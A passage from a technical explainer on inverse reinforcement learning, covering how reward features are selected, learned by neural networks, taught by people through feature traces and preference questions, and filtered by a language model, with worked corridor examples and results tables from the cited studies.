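All these methods need a person to supply the components. Choi and Kim assume that the components include everything that could influence the reward. According to Levine and colleagues, the constructed features let the reward transfer to any new environment where the components are well defined. This transfer is an advantage over a table of rewards, but it doesn't ensure that the algorithm chose the right conjunctions. On the highway where police keep to the right lane and no one else uses it, "fast and in the right lane" fits the demonstrations as well as "fast and police near".

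### Selecting from a large set of candidates

A state made up of continuous quantities such as angles and speeds may have no obvious yes-or-no components. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts with every state variable, every square and every product of two different variables as candidate features. With d variables this gives d + d(d+1)/2 candidates, or 14 for four variables.

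A learner that matches the expert's average of every variable and every product also matches the means, variances and covariances of the states the expert visits. In the corridor with the prize in the third cell, adding the squared cell number as a feature is enough to rule out the coin-flip policy that walks away from the prize. The expert's discounted total of the squared cell number is 90, while the coin flip's is 123.3. Matching the expert's totals for both the cell number and its square forces the average cell to be 3 and the variance to be zero, so the learner must stay in the third cell. The reward −(x − 3)², where x is the cell number, makes staying there uniquely optimal.

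Quadratic features also have limits. Spending half the time in cell 2 and half in cell 4 gives the same mean and variance as spending three quarters in cell 3 and an eighth at each end, so matching these totals cannot distinguish the two. A quadratic reward also has at most one peak. If an eight-cell corridor has equal prizes in the second and seventh cells, and the expert goes to the nearer prize and stays there, a quadratic reward could not make the expert's policy optimal.

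Baimukashev and colleagues then reduce the list, to limit the effect of noise and accidental correlations:

1. Estimate how densely the expert's recorded states cluster around each state.
2. Multiply these densities along each demonstration to estimate the demonstration's probability.
3. Test how well each candidate's total along a demonstration predicts the logarithm of that probability.
4. Keep the best predictors and fit their weights by maximum entropy.

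In the maximum entropy model, a path's log-probability is a weighted sum of its feature totals plus a constant. Each candidate needs only one test, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

They tested the method on three standard control problems: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm above a given height. The experts were policies trained on the true reward and supplied 100 to 200 demonstrations per task. The table gives the average true return over ten test runs. The last row comes from published results for agents trained on the true reward.

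| Features | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Two-link arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.78 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Random selection | −846.87 | 8.41 | −499.83 |
| Hand-picked | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Selected by the method | −216.84 | 454.9 | −134.64 |
| Trained on the true reward | −156.99 | 500 | −73.50 |

On the cart and pole, the full candidate list can express every reward the selected list can, but the policy learned with the full list earned about a quarter as much. Baimukashev and colleagues attribute this to noise or spurious correlations. The hand-picked features also failed on two of the three tasks, although the experimenters had refined them by trial and error.

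The true rewards in the last two tasks are not quadratic. The cart earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, and the arm loses 1 for every step before it reaches the target height. The policy from the selected features still kept the pole up for about 455 of 500 steps. On the arm, it took about 61 more steps than an agent trained on the true reward. The tests used the same dynamics as the demonstrations, so they measure how well the reward reproduces the behaviour under those dynamics, not how well it transfers to others.

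The selection step treats the states along a path as independent, so it measures how often the expert visits a state without considering whether the expert could have avoided it. If every road to work crosses the same bridge, the bridge looks important. These tasks may not expose this weakness. The step also needs demonstrations that differ from one another, because it can't compute correlations from identical ones.

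### Replacing the list with a neural network

Since the mid-2010s, methods have often replaced the list of features with a neural network that computes the reward. Designers then don't have to guess which conjunctions or polynomials of features to include, but more reward functions fit the demonstrations equally well.

In the five-cell corridor with the prize at the end, if the features are the cell number and a constant, all rewards that make the expert's policy uniquely optimal are the same up to scale and an added constant. A network flexible enough to give each cell any reward has five free numbers. Setting aside the scale and the constant leaves three, and many combinations of those three fit the expert perfectly. Because these rewards all fit the demonstrations equally well, something other than the data has to determine which one the algorithm returns.

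Budhraja and Oates evolve a population of neural networks that take the features as input and return the value of a state. Each network starts with its inputs connected directly to the output, and random changes add neurons and connections. A network scores +1 for each demonstrated state where its policy moves in the expert's direction, −1 where it moves in the opposite direction and 0 otherwise. The search ends when a network reproduces all the demonstrated actions.

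In the corridor, any network whose values rise from left to right gets a perfect score. Subtracting the discounted value of the next cell from each cell's value turns the values into rewards:

- Values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give rewards of (−0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, 0.5).
- Values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 give rewards of (−0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −86, 10).

Both sets of rewards reproduce the expert's choice in every cell. Suppose mud then makes the fourth cell take two steps to cross. Under the first set, an agent in the third cell still heads for the prize, as the expert would. Under the second, it stays where it is, because crossing is now worth about −75 and staying is worth −6.

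The ambiguity is harmless when copying the expert in the original environment, but not when using the reward in a new environment or learning what the expert values. Training a network for those uses requires demonstrations under several dynamics to narrow the choice of reward functions. Penalizing complicated functions also narrows the choice, but it only replaces the assumption that the reward is linear with an assumption that it is smooth or simple.

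### Asking people for a missing feature

Sometimes the raw state contains the relevant quantity, but no one has written a formula for it, and there are too few demonstrations for a network to learn it. For example, a robot arm's state may include the positions of its joints and of a laptop, while its feature list omits the distance between them. A person can teach the robot that feature separately from the task.

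Roboticists have designed a type of input for this purpose, the feature trace. The person moves the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, without letting it rise again along the way. To teach "near the laptop", the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away to a comfortable distance. Each pair of states along the trace is then a labelled comparison, because the earlier state must score higher. A trace of 21 states provides 210 comparisons. A small neural network φ(s) can learn from them by making the probability

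exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

high whenever s comes before s′. The trained network joins the feature list, and the algorithm fits the weights again.

Teaching the feature separately needs much less data than learning the whole reward, because a demonstration mixes the effects of all the features while a trace isolates one. But the network can instead learn something else that falls steadily along the trace. If the person always moves the arm away from the laptop towards the left, the network may learn how far right the arm is rather than how close it is to the laptop. Recording traces in several directions and moving the laptop between traces both help.

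When several features are missing, the teacher has to decide which to teach first. Haug and colleagues propose a greedy rule called TRGREEDY. In each round, the teacher teaches the available feature that would most reduce the teaching risk, which is the length of the part of the true reward weights that the learner's features cannot represent. The learner then trains a new policy with the larger set of features.

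For example, suppose the true weights are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the learner starts with none of the four features. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the initial risk is 1.

| Features taught | Risk, largest weight first | Root-mean-square risk, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the risk is meant to improve the learner's performance, but it does not always do so. If the weight of 0.8 belongs to the weather, which no policy can influence, a teacher following the rule teaches the weather first and the learner's behaviour does not improve. The teacher could instead simulate the learner with each candidate feature and choose the one that gives the best policy. In their gridworld experiments, Haug and colleagues found that TRGREEDY clearly beat a random order and did slightly worse than choosing by simulated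 performance. But the simulation takes far longer, and the teacher must know which algorithm the learner uses. With TRGREEDY, the teacher needs to know only the true weights and what the learner cannot see.

Few experts could write down their true weights, but someone who can rank the missing considerations by importance can still apply the rule approximately if the features have comparable scales.

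### When a listed feature has no useful demonstrations

A fitted reward can also ignore an important feature that is already in the feature set. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might watch the tilt of the cup but forget to keep it away from the laptop. Adding features would make this worse, because the algorithm would have more ways to explain the same paths. The robot needs information about the feature it already has.

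Merker and colleagues identify such features by how widely they vary between demonstrations. The robot then says, for instance, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. They fit the reward on the assumption that the original demonstrations are informative about every feature except those in doubt, and that the new ones are informative mainly about those in doubt.

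In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. The list had four features: the distances to the laptop, the table and the person, and the tilt of the cup. Ten demonstrations ignored one or two of these features, and up to five more demonstrations followed. When the first ten ignored one feature, asking about the features the method chose worked better than asking about random ones. It also helped when they ignored two, but how much depended on the pair. When the ignored feature was the distance to the table, the robot did well from the start, because paths that suited the other three features also happened to stay close to the table.

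Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations after a request with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task with its current reward, and after being told which feature the robot was uncertain about. Reward fell by 1.8% of the range between the worst and best test paths with no guidance, fell by 1.6% after watching, and rose by 2.1% after the explanation.

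The difference is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the special weighting used in the fitting. Without that weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, no better than the others. When the weighting was applied to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. An explanation therefore helps mainly because it lets the robot know which feature the person had in mind, which justifies the weighting. After an explanation, people also let the other features vary more, whereas after watching the robot they often misjudged which feature was the problem. The explanations did not significantly reduce the reported workload. Five people preferred them, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

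Demonstrating again puts the work back on someone who has already had trouble showing the feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, therefore have the robot show two paths and ask which is better. The model of the answer is

P(first path preferred) = exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(first)) / (exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(first)) + exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(second))),

where βᵢ is how much attention the person pays to feature i, and φᵢ is that feature's total along the path. The robot picks the pair of paths whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the weights most.

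Ordinarily, the uncertainty comes straight from the earlier demonstrations, including whatever false impression they gave about the neglected features. The new method edits it first:

- For features that the demonstrations cover well, it keeps the estimated weights and their uncertainty.
- For neglected features, it discards the estimates and treats every weight as equally plausible.
- For features that a language model judges irrelevant, it pulls the weights towards zero.

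The remaining uncertainty is then mostly about the neglected features, so the robot automatically chooses questions about them.

In two simulated settings with one or two neglected features, the edited starting point improved the recovered reward by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with the usual method. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions about carrying a utensil near a stove. If the method wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started out worse than the usual method.

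A study with 12 people tested both starting points, each with and without an explanation naming the neglected feature. After ten questions per task, the edited starting point and the explanation had both significantly improved the recovered reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. People also found the questions easier with an explanation. They reported much less physical effort than a separate group who had given corrective demonstrations (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload scale), though the difference in overall workload was not significant. In both this study and the one with demonstrations, the experimenters told the robot which feature was neglected, so neither study measures what happens when people answer a question about the wrong feature.

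Explanations can also hurt performance if the robot keeps using them. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance rose over the first few questions and then declined. The answers kept raising the weight on the named feature, and because the weight vector has a fixed maximum length, the other weights shrank. The answers contained no information about how to balance the named feature against the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the uncertainty falls, but leave that for later work.

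None of this repairs a missing feature, as the diner example shows. After the menu of A and B, a learner with both features could usefully ask whether the diner prefers a good cheap meal to an equally cheap poor one. A learner without the quality feature would never ask this, because the two meals look identical to it and the answer could not change its weights.

Unlike the distracted coffee carrier, the diner paid attention to quality throughout, but price and quality never varied separately. Discarding what was learned about quality from the diner's choices would lose the true and useful fact that the weights on price and quality add up to 1. Before using the edited starting point, a user should therefore check whether the neglected feature could have varied independently in the demonstrations. If it couldn't, the variation between demonstrations is not evidence about attention.

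### Language models as a source of features

A language model could supply missing features because it can provide knowledge that neither the demonstrations nor the feature list contain, such as the fact that people dislike hot coffee passing over their laps. The experiments by Merker and colleagues test a more modest use, in which the model evaluates features already on the list.

In the first of their papers, they added the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker to the four relevant features. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one feature at a time, whether a typical person would consider it necessary for the task. With this filter, targeted requests matched or beat random ones in every configuration. In the paper on preference questions, a version that used only the language model's judgement of which features were irrelevant did better than the usual method but worse than the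 full method. The language model's general knowledge therefore accounts for some of the gain, and correcting the neglected features accounts for much of the rest.

These tests favour the filter, because the simulated demonstrators never cared about the added objects. The instructions also told GPT-5.2 to reject any feature whose importance was unclear. Because the filter models a typical person, it gets unusual preferences wrong. If a real user did want the cup kept away from the fork, the filter would remove that feature and make a complete list incomplete.

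A new feature proposed by a language model needs to pass two checks. First, the robot must be able to compute it from its recorded state, which may not be possible for a feature like "over someone's lap". Second, it must improve predictions of choices that weren't used for fitting, because with maximum-likelihood fitting, adding a feature never worsens the fit to the choices that were used, even if the feature is irrelevant. A feature that passes both checks can still be a stand-in for something else, so it's worth asking the expert about it.

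### Choosing a remedy

If the recorded state lacks a quantity that the expert responds to, the remedy is to record it. Otherwise, how to improve the features depends on what the reward will be used for and how varied the demonstrations are.

| Use of the reward | Few demonstrations, or all from similar situations | Many demonstrations from varied situations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert in the same environment | Select or combine known candidates | Use a neural network |
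| Planning in a new environment | Ask people for features, then ask preference questions | Combine or select features that are also defined in the new environment; use a network if the demonstrations cover several dynamics |
| Learning what the expert wants | Ask people | Build features that a person can read, then ask the expert about the doubtful ones |

Conjunctions suit rewards that depend on thresholds and exceptions, such as a speed limit that applies only near police. Polynomials suit continuous control, where the expert keeps a few quantities close to a target. A user who has few demonstrations and needs a reward for a new environment should use the remaining effort to ask questions. A single answer about two options that differ in one feature can resolve an ambiguity that would remain after thousands of similar demonstrations.
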